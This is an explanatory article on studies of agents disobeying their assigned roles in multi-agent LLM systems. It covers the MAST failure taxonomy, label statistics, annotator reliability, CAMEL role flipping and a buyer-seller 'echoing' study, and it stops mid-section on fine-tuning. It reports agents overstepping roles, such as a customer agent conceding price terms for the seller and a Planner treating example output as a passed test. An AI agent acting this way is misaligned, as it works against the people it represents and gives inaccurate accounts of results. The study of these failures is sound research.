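# Disobeyed roles in studies of why multi-agent LLM systems fail

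## Roles in multi-agent systems and how failed runs are labelled

A multi-agent LLM system is a program in which several agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), work on one task by passing messages to each other. Developers build such systems to split up long tasks, run parts of the work in parallel and let agents specialise, usually by giving each agent a role such as planning, writing code or checking it. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have read the logs of failed runs and labelled each thing that went wrong, with one label for an agent that disobeyed its role. Researchers disagree about how common that failure is and whether fixing roles would make the systems much better.

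The usual reference is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from a group at UC Berkeley. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures into 14 modes, one of which is "disobey role specification". The modes fall into three categories: system design, which includes disobeyed roles; inter-agent misalignment, which covers breakdowns in how agents inform and heed each other; and task verification. The researchers were responding to the poor performance of such systems. ChatDev, a simulated software company made up of LLM agents, solved only 10 of 30 programming tasks, even though tasks such as Tic-Tac-Toe and Sudoku have many solutions online. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reports that a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent solved 24 of the same 30. However, this compares a strong reasoning model with recorded ChatDev runs, and the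 paper attributes the gap to the model.

### Agents and their roles

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Cemri and colleagues define one by its prompt, which sets the starting state; the conversation so far, which is the current state; and some ability to act on an environment, for instance by calling a tool. They define a multi-agent system as a collection of agents "designed to interact through orchestration". In practice, a fixed program or a lead agent decides which agent receives each message and when.

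In many teams, every agent runs on the same model. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) represents the creation of an agent as ρ(LLM, P), where ρ gives the language model a role by assigning it the system prompt P (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts). ChatDev's CEO and programmer therefore differ only in their instructions and the messages they have seen. Such a role constrains an agent only through the model's tendency to follow instructions, unless the surrounding code also enforces it, for example by withholding a tool from the agent or never giving it the last word.

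A role specification is the part of an agent's instructions that states what the agent is responsible for, what it may decide and what it must leave to others. Many specifications cover only the responsibility. ChatDev's prompt for its chief product officer (CPO), which *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* reprints in part, makes the agent "responsible for all product-related matters". Cemri and colleagues wrote a more specific line for one member of a maths team: "You can solve problems only writing commented Python code." An annotator can check a log against the Python rule and answer yes or no, but would find it much harder to say what would breach the CPO's line, or whether it lets the CPO close a discussion that the CEO wants to continue.

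Descriptions of ChatDev differ slightly in the roles they list. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* lists a CEO, a chief technology officer (CTO), a programmer, a reviewer and a tester, while *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven roles, adding the CPO and a designer. The simulated company works through design, coding and testing in that order. Qian and colleagues divide each phase into subtasks and assign exactly two agents to each. The instructor gives directions, the assistant responds with a solution, and they continue until they agree. Their system prompts are mostly symmetrical and cover the subtask's goal, the roles, the available tools, the communication rules, the stopping conditions and the behaviour to avoid.

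Qian and colleagues name "role flipping" as a known hazard of such dialogues, along with repeated instructions and fake replies, and they wrote ChatDev's prompts partly to prevent it. But ChatDev also includes a deliberate "role reversal", in which the assistant is told to question the instructor about a vague instruction before answering, for example to get the exact name of a software dependency. Anyone labelling ChatDev logs has to know this, because an assistant that starts directing its instructor may be breaking its role or doing what the designers wanted.

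### The seven systems in MAST

Topology means who speaks to whom, in what order, and who may end the run. Cemri and colleagues picked seven open-source systems that differ in topology and purpose.

| System | Purpose and team | Topology |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Writes software by imitating a software firm's standard procedures; managers, an architect, an engineer and a quality-assurance engineer | Assembly line: work passes down a chain with no loop back |
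| ChatDev | Writes software through staged conversations in a simulated firm; roles as above | Chain of phases, with a two-agent dialogue inside each subtask |
| HyperAgent | Fixes bugs in existing code; a Planner with a Navigator, an Editor and an Executor | Tree with the Planner at its root |
| AppWorld | Runs errands across mock apps such as e-mail and a music player; a supervisor and one agent per app | Star: the supervisor talks to each app agent one to one |
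| AG2 (formerly AutoGen) | A toolkit for building agent teams; in the Berkeley maths scenario, a student agent and an assistant that can run Python | None built in: the developer chooses |
| Magentic-One | A generalist team for open-ended tasks on the web and in files | Star |
| OpenManus | A general-purpose team inspired by the commercial agent Manus | Hierarchy |

AppWorld is, strictly speaking, a benchmark, a set of imitation services with tasks to carry out in them. The Berkeley group built the team on top of it, starting from a single-agent baseline, and divided the work unusually sharply. Each app agent has the documentation for its own service. Only the supervisor has the user's passwords and contact details, and the app agents have instructions to ask the supervisor for anything they lack.

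Descriptions of the same system's topology do not always match. Cemri and colleagues class ChatDev as a "hierarchical workflow" in one place and as a directed acyclic graph (a set of steps whose arrows never lead back to an earlier step) in another, and *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* describes it as a chain. These descriptions can all be right, because the job titles suggest a ranking of agents while the code fixes an order of steps. The agent with the higher-ranking title does not necessarily have the power to overrule the other agent or end the conversation.

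*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent has its own private context, some MAST modes, such as the loss of a shared conversation history, do not arise. Counts from these seven systems may not apply to such teams.

### From a trace to a label

A trace is the full log of one run, with every message, tool call and result. Traces in the Berkeley collection average over 15,000 lines. The group had no settled list of failures to look for, so they used open coding, a technique from grounded theory, a branch of qualitative research in which researchers develop categories from the material instead of testing a preset hypothesis.

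In open coding, an annotator reads the log, marks a passage where something goes wrong, gives it a short name (a "code") and writes a memo about it. When something similar turns up later, the annotator compares it with the existing codes and either reuses one or creates another. This continues until further logs produce no new codes, which researchers call saturation. The annotators then group related codes, merge or split them, and define each resulting category.

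In one HyperAgent trace, the agents had to fix a bug in the plotting library matplotlib. The Navigator, whose job is to find the relevant code, also worked out a possible fix in its private reasoning, but sent the Planner only the code it had found. Later the Executor remarked that some output was "just an example", and the Planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test as passed. Someone labelling this trace without preset categories might write "searcher starts solving", "keeps the fix to itself" and "takes an example for a result". Cemri and colleagues use the trace to illustrate two MAST failure modes, disobeying a role specification and withholding information.

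Labels like these are useful only if different people reading the same trace assign the same ones. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw rate of agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cemri and colleagues follow a common convention that counts values above 0.8 as strong agreement.

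Suppose two annotators each check 100 traces for an agent that broke its role. Each marks 50 traces, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on half by chance, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the label is rare and each annotator marks only 5 traces, with no overlap, they still agree on 90 of the 100, all of them traces that neither marked. But chance agreement is now 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa falls to about −0.05, slightly worse than guessing. A kappa pooled over 14 labels can therefore be high even if the annotators hardly ever agree about one rare label.

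Reading thousands of lines per run is slow, so researchers also use an LLM annotator, a language model prompted to read a trace and assign the labels. They check its labels against the human annotators' labels using the same statistic.

### What a count of labels can show

Studies commonly report a failure's frequency as either a share of runs or a share of labels, and the two can give very different numbers for the same data. If annotators give 100 failed runs a total of 400 labels, and 20 of those runs have one role-violation label each, then role violations appear in 20% of the runs but make up 5% of the labels.

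Role violations can also become a larger share of labels when agents follow their roles exactly as well as before. If the developers fixed a looping bug that had produced 200 of the 400 labels, role violations would rise from 5% to 10% of labels. The percentages for MAST's three categories are shares of labels, so they add up to 100. Shares of runs need not add up to 100, because one run can show failures from all three categories. A reader who mistakes the MAST percentages for shares of runs will therefore usually underestimate how common a given failure is.

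Neither share shows that a failure caused anything. Suppose 60 of 100 runs fail, and annotators find role violations in 30 of the failed runs. If they also find role violations in 20 of the 40 successful runs, the rate is half in both groups, and the label does not help predict whether a run failed. A study of only failed runs cannot make this comparison. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only incorrect runs, and lists as a limitation that it may miss problems in correct ones. It also lets annotators give a run several labels, because several causes may interact. Cemri and colleagues did label successful runs, and those received failure labels too.

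The matplotlib trace shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a failure, even in a single run. The Navigator overstepped its role by thinking about a fix, but that did no obvious harm. The run more likely failed because the fix never reached the Planner and the Planner misread the test output. The team might well have done better if the Navigator had overstepped further and sent the fix along. Researchers can get stronger evidence about causes by changing the role prompts or the topology, rerunning the same tasks and comparing the results. Even then, a rewritten prompt often changes several things at once, and it takes some care to tell which of them helped.

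The most direct reading of the published counts is that agents rarely violate their roles, and that developers should work on other failures first. Some think role failures are undercounted, perhaps because annotators file them under a similar label, or because a vague role specification leaves an agent with little to disobey. Cemri and colleagues themselves argue that the main thing to fix is the design of the team, including its roles, and that better models will not be enough. They compare the agents to capable people in a badly structured organisation, who can still fail together. Their claim does not depend on agents disobeying often, since a team can also fail when every agent keeps to a badly designed role.

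## The view that role violations are a rare cause of failure

The best evidence that role violations are rare is MAST's counts. Cemri and colleagues released three versions of their paper in 2025, each with a diagram showing how often each of the 14 failure modes occurred. The March version covers 151 runs of five systems, the April version about 200 runs of seven systems, and the October version 1,642 runs. Role violation (mode 1.2 in the table below) means that an agent breaks any responsibility or constraint of its role. It is the least frequent mode in the March version and the second least frequent in the other two.

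The table gives each mode as a percentage of all the labels in that version.

| Failure mode | March 2025 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | 15.2 | 10.98 | 11.8 |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | 1.57 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 Step repetition | 11.5 | 17.14 | 15.7 |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | 2.36 | 3.33 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 6.54 | 9.82 | 12.4 |
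| System design, total | 37.17 | 41.77 | 44.2 |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | 5.50 | 2.33 | 2.2 |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | 2.09 | 11.65 | 6.8 |
| 2.3 Task derailment | 5.50 | 7.15 | 7.4 |
| 2.4 Information withholding | 6.02 | 1.66 | 0.85 |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | 4.71 | 0.17 | 1.9 |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | 7.59 | 13.98 | 13.2 |
| Inter-agent misalignment, total | 31.41 | 36.94 | 32.3 |
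| 3.1 Premature termination | 8.64 | 7.82 | 6.2 |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | 9.16 | 6.82 | 8.2 |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | 13.61 | 6.66 | 9.1 |
| Task verification, total | 31.41 | 21.30 | 23.5 |

In October, step repetition (an agent redoing work the team has already finished) had about ten times as many labels as role violation. Reasoning-action mismatch, where an agent reasons its way to one action and then takes another, had about nine times as many, and disobeying the task specification had about eight times as many. In one example of disobeying the task specification, a user asked ChatDev for a chess game that reads moves in standard notation such as "Ke8", and it delivered one that takes pairs of board coordinates.

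Some other failure modes varied widely between versions. Failing to ask for clarification rose from about 2% to almost 12%, then fell to about 7%, while role violation stayed below 2% throughout. This consistency is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because all three versions use the same basic taxonomy and the same kind of annotator, so a blind spot in either would carry over between versions.

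The March figure for role violation is consistent with the category total in the diagram. The table's five percentages for system design (15.2, 1.57, 11.5, 2.36 and 6.54) add up to 37.17, the total in the diagram. The sum would be the same if two modes in the category had been swapped, so it is a weaker check on any single row than on the category.

### From labels to runs

The diagrams give percentages without label counts, but the rounded figures limit what the counts could be. In April the rarest mode has 0.17% of the labels. If that is a single label, the total must be between 571 and 606, and 601 is the only total in that range for which all 14 percentages match whole numbers of labels. Role violation then accounts for 3 of the 601 labels. The 14 March percentages similarly fit a total of 382, with 6 labels for role violation. These counts are inferred from the rounded percentages, not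 reported in the paper.

Each run gets the label for a mode at most once, so role violation is as far behind the other modes when counted by runs as when counted by labels. It appeared in 6 of 151 runs in March (about 4%) and in 3 of about 200 runs in April (about 1.5%). Step repetition appeared in 44 of the March runs (29%) and in about half of the April runs.

The fall between March and April could easily be chance, because the counts are so small. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.5% to 8.5% with 6 cases in 151 runs, and about 0.3% to 4% with 3 cases in 200 runs, so the two ranges overlap. The mix of systems also changed between the two versions, which would shift the percentages even if no agent behaved differently.

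Even so, the run counts put an upper limit on the gain from fixing role violations. In March, Cemri and colleagues reported failure rates between 15%, for AG2 on maths problems, and 87%, for AppWorld. If every role violation caused its run to fail, and nothing else was wrong with those runs, preventing all the violations would have saved at most 6 of the 151 runs in March, or 3 of the 200 in April. This would hardly be noticeable in systems that fail at least three times out of four.

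This limit holds even if a role violation early in a run sets off other failures later, because it already counts everything that went wrong in that run as caused by the role violation. Failures do seem to cluster. In the March data, the correlations between the three categories of failure were between 0.43 and 0.52, and the paper suggests that one failure may cascade into others. To argue that the true share is above the limit, someone would have to show that role violations happened in many runs where nobody marked them.

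Cemri and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, and role violation was at 0% in both groups for both systems. Both systems imitate software firms, so one would look there first for agents stepping outside their roles. If role violations explained why some of these runs failed and others succeeded, the label should appear among the failures.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, though. Zero cases in 30 runs is still compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. And since neither group has any role violations, the comparison can't show how harmful one is when it does happen. The zeros are also slightly at odds with the paper's own example of this failure mode, which comes from ChatDev. In the phase where the simulated firm decides what to build, the CPO "occasionally assumed the CEO's role" by settling the product vision alone.

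In the group's public data release, none of the first ten ChatDev runs, all on GPT-4o, has the role label. One of these runs has at least nine of the other labels, including disobeying the task, repeating steps, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, but according to the annotator every agent still kept to its role.

### What the 42% for system design includes

People who have seen only a summary of MAST may think that role violations are a common cause of failure, because the largest of its three categories, system design, sounds as if it is about roles. In the April version, this category accounts for 41.77% of failures, usually rounded to 42%. In the March version, Cemri and colleagues define it as failures arising from poor system architecture, poor conversation management, unclear or violated task specifications, and "inadequate definition or adherence to the roles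 and responsibilities of the agents". A reader who remembers only the last part of this definition could think that 42% of failures are role problems.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on where LLM agents fail, describes specification problems as "ambiguous role definitions or absent termination criteria" and reports that they make up about 42% of observed failures. A reader would assume from this that unclear roles account for a good part of the 42%.

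Role violation contributes half a percentage point to the category's share of failure labels. In the inferred April counts, it accounts for 3 of the category's 251 labels. About 91% of the labels are for step repetition (103), disobeying the task specification (66) and being unaware of the termination conditions (59). Role violation was also a small part of the category in the other two versions, at about 4% in March and 3% in October.

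"Ambiguous role definitions" is also a poor description because MAST has no mode for it. Mode 1.2 is for an agent that disobeys its role, and an annotator who finds a vague role description has no label for it. Unclear roles may cause some of the repeated steps, or some of the cases where no agent seems to know when to stop. But the labels record only what the agents did, so the 42% isn't evidence either way about the cause. The share of runs with a system-design failure must also be higher than 42%, since a run typically has two or three labels.

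### Role violations with weaker models

The main evidence against the view that role violations are rare comes from runs on open models, which Cemri and colleagues labelled with the same taxonomy. They ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba, and on CodeLlama-7B, an older and much smaller coding model from Meta, with 100 runs for each combination of system and model. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two columns before it.

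| Model and system | Runs with a role violation (of 100) | Share of labels | Labels of all kinds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, ChatDev | 4 | about 1.4% | about 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, MetaGPT | 1 | about 0.5% | about 2 |
| CodeLlama-7B, ChatDev | 45 | about 5.6% | about 8 |
| CodeLlama-7B, MetaGPT | 12 | about 2.1% | about 6 |

With Qwen, role violations were about as frequent as the main counts would suggest. With CodeLlama, an agent broke its role in almost half of the ChatDev runs. Role violations are therefore rare only with some models, and they may not be rare in a team built on a small model.

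This barely shows in role violations' share of labels, which is only 5.6% for those ChatDev runs because the other failures also increased. The runs typically have around 8 of the 14 failure modes, compared with about 3 for Qwen.

This makes the 45 runs hard to interpret. The team may have failed partly because its agents left their roles, or CodeLlama-7B may be bad at following instructions of any sort, including its role. The second explanation of the overall pattern seems more likely to me, since so many unrelated things went wrong in the same runs, but the table can't show which is right. A rerun that changes only the role prompts would help.

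With the same model, ChatDev had almost four times as many runs with a role violation as MetaGPT. Perhaps a weak model can easily mix up the instructor and assistant roles in ChatDev's dialogues, while MetaGPT's assembly line involves less conversation and so gives it fewer chances to do so. This is only a guess, but it fits the "role flipping" that ChatDev's designers had worried about.

These open-model runs may also account for most of the role violations behind the 1.5% in October. The public release has 1,642 runs and includes Qwen and CodeLlama among its five models. Stanford AIMS Lab's online copy of the labels, *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, has 1,242 runs and lists only GPT-4o and Claude. The difference is exactly 400 runs, the size of the open-model table. The match isn't perfect, since only the public release lists GPT-4o-mini, but it seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

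If the 400 runs are in the October count, the arithmetic goes as follows:

- The open-model runs have 62 role violations (4 + 1 + 45 + 12) among roughly 1,860 labels.
- The Stanford AIMS Lab page has a score for each system, from 0.088 to 0.206. The score appears to be the fraction of the 14 labels that the annotator marked as present, which would mean 1.2 to 2.9 labels per run, or between 1,500 and 3,600 labels for the 1,242 runs.
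- The total is then at most about 5,500 labels, and 1.5% of that is a little over 80 role violations.

So at least about three quarters of the role violations in the October data would come from the 400 open-model runs, including 57 from CodeLlama alone. At most about 20 would be left for the 1,242 runs on GPT-4o and Claude, which is fewer than 2 per 100 runs. This inference has several steps, and the item-level data would settle it. If it's right, it supports the view that role violations are rare, but only for capable models. Developers in late 2026 build teams on much stronger models than any in this dataset, and on this view their agents should break their roles even less often. MAST has no data to check this.

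### Whether the annotator can measure so rare a label

The discussion so far assumes that the labels are correct. Most of them come from an LLM annotator, OpenAI's o1, which agreed with human experts on 94% of its decisions when Cemri and colleagues tested it. That rate is good enough for a failure mode found in half of the runs, but much less reassuring for one found in three runs.

In the April data, the annotator made about 2,800 yes-or-no decisions, one for each of 14 modes in about 200 runs, and labeled only three runs as role violations. If 6% of the decisions are wrong, there are about 168 errors, but nobody knows how many of them concern role violation. If the error rate on that mode were also 6%, the annotator would have made about 12 errors on it. At most three of these could be false alarms, so the rest would be role violations that it missed.

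The true number of runs with a role violation is the three labels, minus the false alarms, plus the misses. With f false alarms and 12 − f misses, that comes to

3 − f + (12 − f) = 15 − 2f

Since f is between 0 and 3, the true number would be between 9 and 15 runs, or 4.5% to 7.5%, which is three to five times the published count. Role violation would still be far less common than step repetition, so the ranking at the top of the table would not change. But role violations would occur in one run out of every 13 to 22, rather than "almost never".

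Assuming that the annotator's error rate on role violations equals its average may well be too pessimistic. Because role violations are rare on this view, an annotator that always answered no would be right in the great majority of runs without finding a single violation. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure here. It would be more useful to know the annotator's recall (the share of real role violations it finds) and its precision (the share of its role violation labels that are correct).

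For all modes together, the March paper reports a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.83. These are averages dominated by the common modes, so they may not hold for role violation. If they did, the misses and false alarms would nearly cancel, and the count of three would be about right. But a precision of 0.83 implies that about 100 of the 601 April labels are wrong, and if all three role violation labels were among them, the count would include no genuine cases.

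The test of the annotator also probably included no role violations, which would mean that nobody has checked it against a human on a real case. The March paper mentions ten runs in one place. In another it refers to the last round of a study in which three human experts labelled the same runs to measure how well they agreed, and that round had only five runs. If 4% of runs contain a role violation, as in the March count, the chance of finding none is about 66% in ten runs (0.96 to the power of 10) and about 82% in five.

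The human annotators' average kappa of 0.88 has the same weakness, because it pools all the failure modes over ten runs. If none of the three experts used the role label in those runs, kappa for that mode is 0 divided by 0, so it gives no information about their agreement. Cemri and colleagues report no agreement figure for role violation alone, and no later study seems to have published one.

The annotator marked a role violation in 45 of 100 ChatDev runs with CodeLlama, so it does use the label when agents leave their roles often, and presumably in obvious ways. It may still miss subtle cases in teams on stronger models, such as an agent quietly making a decision that belonged to its partner while the conversation otherwise looks sensible.

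### Who has checked the labels

Cemri and colleagues published their paper at NeurIPS 2025 and made the full set of labelled runs public, so in principle anyone can check the counts. But the labels in the main file all come from the LLM annotator. A separate file with human labels covers only 19 runs, from several rounds in which the taxonomy was still changing. The early rounds used 18 or 17 modes and only the last used the final 14, so the codes from different rounds don't correspond. Even if they did, at a rate of 1.5% to 4% one would expect less than one role violation in 19 runs.

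The copy by Stanford AIMS Lab adds no independent check, because it reuses the annotator's labels. Albayaydh and colleagues likewise took their percentages from the paper and state that they did not verify the figures in their review. In the Stanford copy, AppWorld, HyperAgent and OpenManus have exactly the same score, 0.0881, which is surprising for three systems with such different tasks and topologies. This may be a coincidence, since the three sets of runs are probably small, or a mistake in preparing the data, and someone should look into it.

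No published study seems to have had people relabel the MAST runs. Checking role violation alone wouldn't require all 1,642 runs. People reading the 200 April runs should find about three cases if the published count is right and 9 to 15 if the annotator's average error rate applies, a large enough difference to notice. However, they would have to read about three million lines.

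## The view that role failures are more common than the taxonomy shows

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, call disobeying the role specification "a major failure mode" and cite the Berkeley paper for it. That paper doesn't support the claim, since 1.5% of the labels there are for role violation. Their own measurements might support it, since agents overstepped their roles in more than 40% of test cases when they ran ChatDev on two small models.

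If figures like that are right, MAST must understate how common role failures are. Its annotators may put role failures under other labels. Its runs also cut the work into stages and tie each dialogue to a narrow task, which may give agents little chance to leave their roles.

### Role violations under other labels

When an agent leaves its role, MAST often has another label for what it does. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ChatDev. The Code Reviewer's instructions allow only comments and suggestions, but after commenting on a program, it writes a new version of the code itself. If the Programmer then wrote its own version anyway, an annotator could correctly mark step repetition, because the team did the same work twice, or ignored input, because the Programmer discarded the reviewer's code. Neither label would record that the reviewer did the Programmer's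 job.

The same goes for derailment and premature termination. A CEO that starts writing code while the team is still deciding what to build has derailed the discussion. Cemri and colleagues cite a CPO that ends a conversation without the CEO's agreement as an example of role violation. But they define premature termination as ending a dialogue before the agents have exchanged all the necessary information or met their objectives, and the example fits that definition about as well.

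Many of the failures under these four labels could be role violations. In the counts inferred for April 2025, the four make up 194 of the 601 labels: 103 for step repetition, 47 for premature termination, 43 for derailment and 1 for ignored input. If one in ten of these came from an agent leaving its role, and each was in a different run, role violations would appear in about 22 of the 200 runs instead of 3. One in ten is only an illustration, as nobody seems to have estimated the real fraction.

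However, a run can have several labels, so an annotator who notices the reviewer's overreach can mark both role violation and step repetition. The argument therefore works only if the annotator misses the role violation. That is plausible for an LLM annotator checking thousands of lines for 14 kinds of failure, because a repeated step is visible in the messages, while finding a role violation requires comparing a message with the sender's instructions.

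The runs on open models also limit how many role violations could have been recorded under other labels. When ChatDev ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the annotator found derailment in 9 of 100 runs, ignored input in 2 and premature termination in 1, so at most 12 role violations could be hidden under those three labels. Only step repetition, found in 96 of the runs, could include many more.

### What the correlations between modes can show

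Cemri and colleagues discuss the overlap between labels in an appendix. In the October data, the correlations between the three categories are low, at 0.17 to 0.32, which they take as a sign that the categories capture different things. Correlations between individual modes go up to 0.63. They concede that an automated annotator might conflate different root causes when modes have similar symptoms.

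*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* argues that the taxonomy needs fine-grained modes because the same symptom can have different causes. If an agent lacks a piece of information, for example, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored it, or the system may have lost part of the conversation. MAST has a separate mode for each. This is a reasonable defence of the definitions, but it doesn't show whether the annotator applies them correctly to role violations, and neither do the correlations.

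One problem is that substitution lowers a correlation. If the annotator writes "derailment" where it should have written "role violation", the two labels appear together less often, so a low correlation is compatible with a lot of mislabelling. The other problem is rarity. For two yes-or-no labels that occur in shares p and q of the runs, where p is the smaller share, the highest possible correlation is

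√( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

In October, at most about 5% of runs had a role violation, and about half had a repeated step. Even if every run with a role violation also had a repeated step, the correlation between the two would be only about 0.23. The matrix would look much the same whether role violations caused none of the repeated steps or a tenth of them.

### Role flipping in CAMEL

Evidence that agents leave their roles has to come from studies that look for it directly, and the idea that they do so is older than MAST. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) set up dialogues between an "AI user", which gives instructions, and an "AI assistant", which carries them out. To build a trading bot, for example, the user might play a stock trader and the assistant a Python programmer. Their preliminary analysis found role flipping, repeated instructions, empty replies and endless loops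 of messages. The ChatDev paper later listed nearly the same problems.

They addressed this by instructing both agents "Never flip roles!" and adding "Never instruct me!" for the assistant. The assistant also had to begin each answer with "Solution:" and end it by asking for the next request.

This format makes flips easy to detect by machine. In *Under the Surface* (2024), the researchers searched CAMEL dialogues and counted a flip when a user message contained "Solution:" or an assistant message contained "Instruction:", unless the message contained both strings. Messages with neither string, often apologies or empty praise, counted separately as interruptions. The test is crude, since it would miss an assistant that writes "Solution:" and then gives the user orders.

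### Echoing between a buyer and a seller

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied the problem on a much larger scale at Salesforce AI Research. They paired a customer agent with a seller agent in hotel booking, car sales and supply-chain purchasing, and gave each agent its own goals, tools and private information. They tested 22 model configurations as the customer against three as the seller, and collected over 2,500 conversations. A conversation ended when the agents finished the task or when each had taken 12 turns.

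They call it echoing when an agent abandons its identity and takes on its partner's. In one car sale, the seller offered to add a backup camera for another $500. The customer, as if it were the dealer, replied that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The seller called this a great deal and started on the paperwork.

The rate of echoing depended heavily on the model and the setting. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations, GPT-4.1 in 5–13% and GPT-5 in 2–10%. GPT-4o ranged from 58% in car sales to 17% in supply-chain purchasing. Reasoning models averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for models without reasoning, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

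Larger models were not consistently less likely to echo either. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models in the study, echoed in only 11.5% of conversations. This fits poorly with the idea that role failures are limited to weak models and will fade as models improve, although GPT-5, among the newest models in the study, had the lowest rates.

The timing of echoing fits the argument that role failures have little chance to occur in MAST's staged runs. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and two agents in MAST's ChatDev and MetaGPT runs may never talk to each other for that long. But GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, when they echoed at all, began around turns 3 and 4, so echoing can also occur in short dialogues.

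Shekkizhar and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each conversation. On 150 conversations that people also labelled, it agreed with them 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. This is much better evidence than there is for MAST's role label, because the sample had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative cases. But the rates still depend on the judge. When four models judged the same sample, the share found to contain echoing ranged from 28.0% with GPT-4o to 46.2% with GPT-4.1.

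The study provides less evidence on whether echoing makes a task fail. Shekkizhar and colleagues judged only the 93% of conversations that ended in a completed deal, so nobody can use their data to compare echoing in successful and failed runs. They argue that the harm lies in the terms of the deal, which a success rate doesn't measure. That seems right for the car sale above.

They tried several fixes:

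- **Longer role prompts.** The shortest prompt only told the agent that it was a customer agent. The longest added that it represented the customer's interests only and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. This helped some models a little, but Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed at 64% or above with every version.
- **Reminders.** Refreshing the agent's identity every few turns led to disordered conversations.
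- **A required format.** Each reply had to state the agent's role in one field and put the message in another. Echoing fell to 9% on average.

The 9% average comes only from GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Gemini models did not support tools and this kind of output together, so the average leaves out the worst model in the study and shouldn't be compared with the 70% at the top of the range. The fix is still interesting because the agent only has to write down who it is before it speaks.

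The wording of the role may also matter more than these results suggest. "Customer agent" can mean someone who acts for a customer, but it resembles "customer service agent", who represents the seller. Echoing persisted even with the longest prompt, which removes most of this ambiguity, so the ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

The larger difficulty is applying the result to MAST. Shekkizhar and colleagues distinguish their setting, where agents have private information and may have competing goals, from teams that share a goal and an orchestrator. When they tested a medical consultation, in which the doctor and the patient want the same thing, they observed echoing only with GPT-5 (2%), Gemini-2.5 (15–18%) and Llama-3.1-8B (30%). They suggest that the doctor's clear authority keeps the agents in their roles. A software team with a boss and subordinates seems closer to the consultation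 than to the car sale.

### Overstepping in ChatDev and MetaGPT

Two studies from 2026 avoid this difficulty because they measure role failures in teams that MAST also covers. Zhou and colleagues ran ChatDev on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 500 tasks from SWE-Dev, a benchmark for adding features to existing code. They counted a test case as overstepping if an agent crossed its role boundary at least once in ten turns. Agents overstepped in 46.4% of cases with Qwen and 43.4% with Llama, mostly in the early discussions between the CEO and CPO agents.

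The Qwen figure depends partly on how strictly the researchers read a formatting marker. ChatDev's agents end a discussion by writing this marker followed by their decision. Accepting malformed markers gives a rate of 67.0%, about 20 points higher than accepting only correct ones. This is odd, because when choosing training data the researchers also took a correct marker as the sign that no agent had overstepped, so one would expect the lenient count to be lower.

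Yang and colleagues instead used GPT-4o as a judge. They gave it the definitions of all the roles and one agent's output, and asked whether the agent had performed another role's work. Discussing or suggesting such work did not count. They labelled a balanced sample of 100 outputs by hand without seeing GPT-4o's answers, and agreed with it in 96–100% of cases, depending on the role.

On 2,000 SWE-Dev tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, they found that a few roles did nearly all the overstepping:

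| Team | Role | Tasks in which the role overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | CEO | 35.7% |
| ChatDev | CPO | 31.9% |
| ChatDev | Code Reviewer | 18.5% |
| ChatDev | CTO, Programmer, Tester | 0.7–1.4% each |
| MetaGPT | Product Manager | 19.2% |
| MetaGPT | Project Manager | 15.7% |
| MetaGPT | Architect, Engineer, QA Engineer | 0.6–2.1% each |

Apart from the Code Reviewer, the roles that overstep are managers, possibly because a programmer has an obvious thing to produce, while a manager's role specification is vague and the model has to guess where the job ends. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that smaller models overstep more, from 35.8% of ChatDev tasks with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 55.9% with the smallest one they tried.

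The two studies overlap on one test: both ran ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B on SRDD, a set of 1,200 software descriptions that ChatDev's designers compiled. Zhou and colleagues report overstepping in 81.3% of cases, and Yang and colleagues in 42.7%. Since the team, model and tasks were the same, most of the difference must come from how each study decided what counted as overstepping, though generation settings may also have contributed. Both rates are far above anything in MAST's main counts, but either is uncertain by a factor of about two.

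### Training agents to stay in role

Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They collected ChatDev dialogues in which the CEO and the CPO had kept to their roles, and used them to fine-tune a copy of the model for each role with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. They added a term to the training objective that rewards an agent for output resembling its role description.

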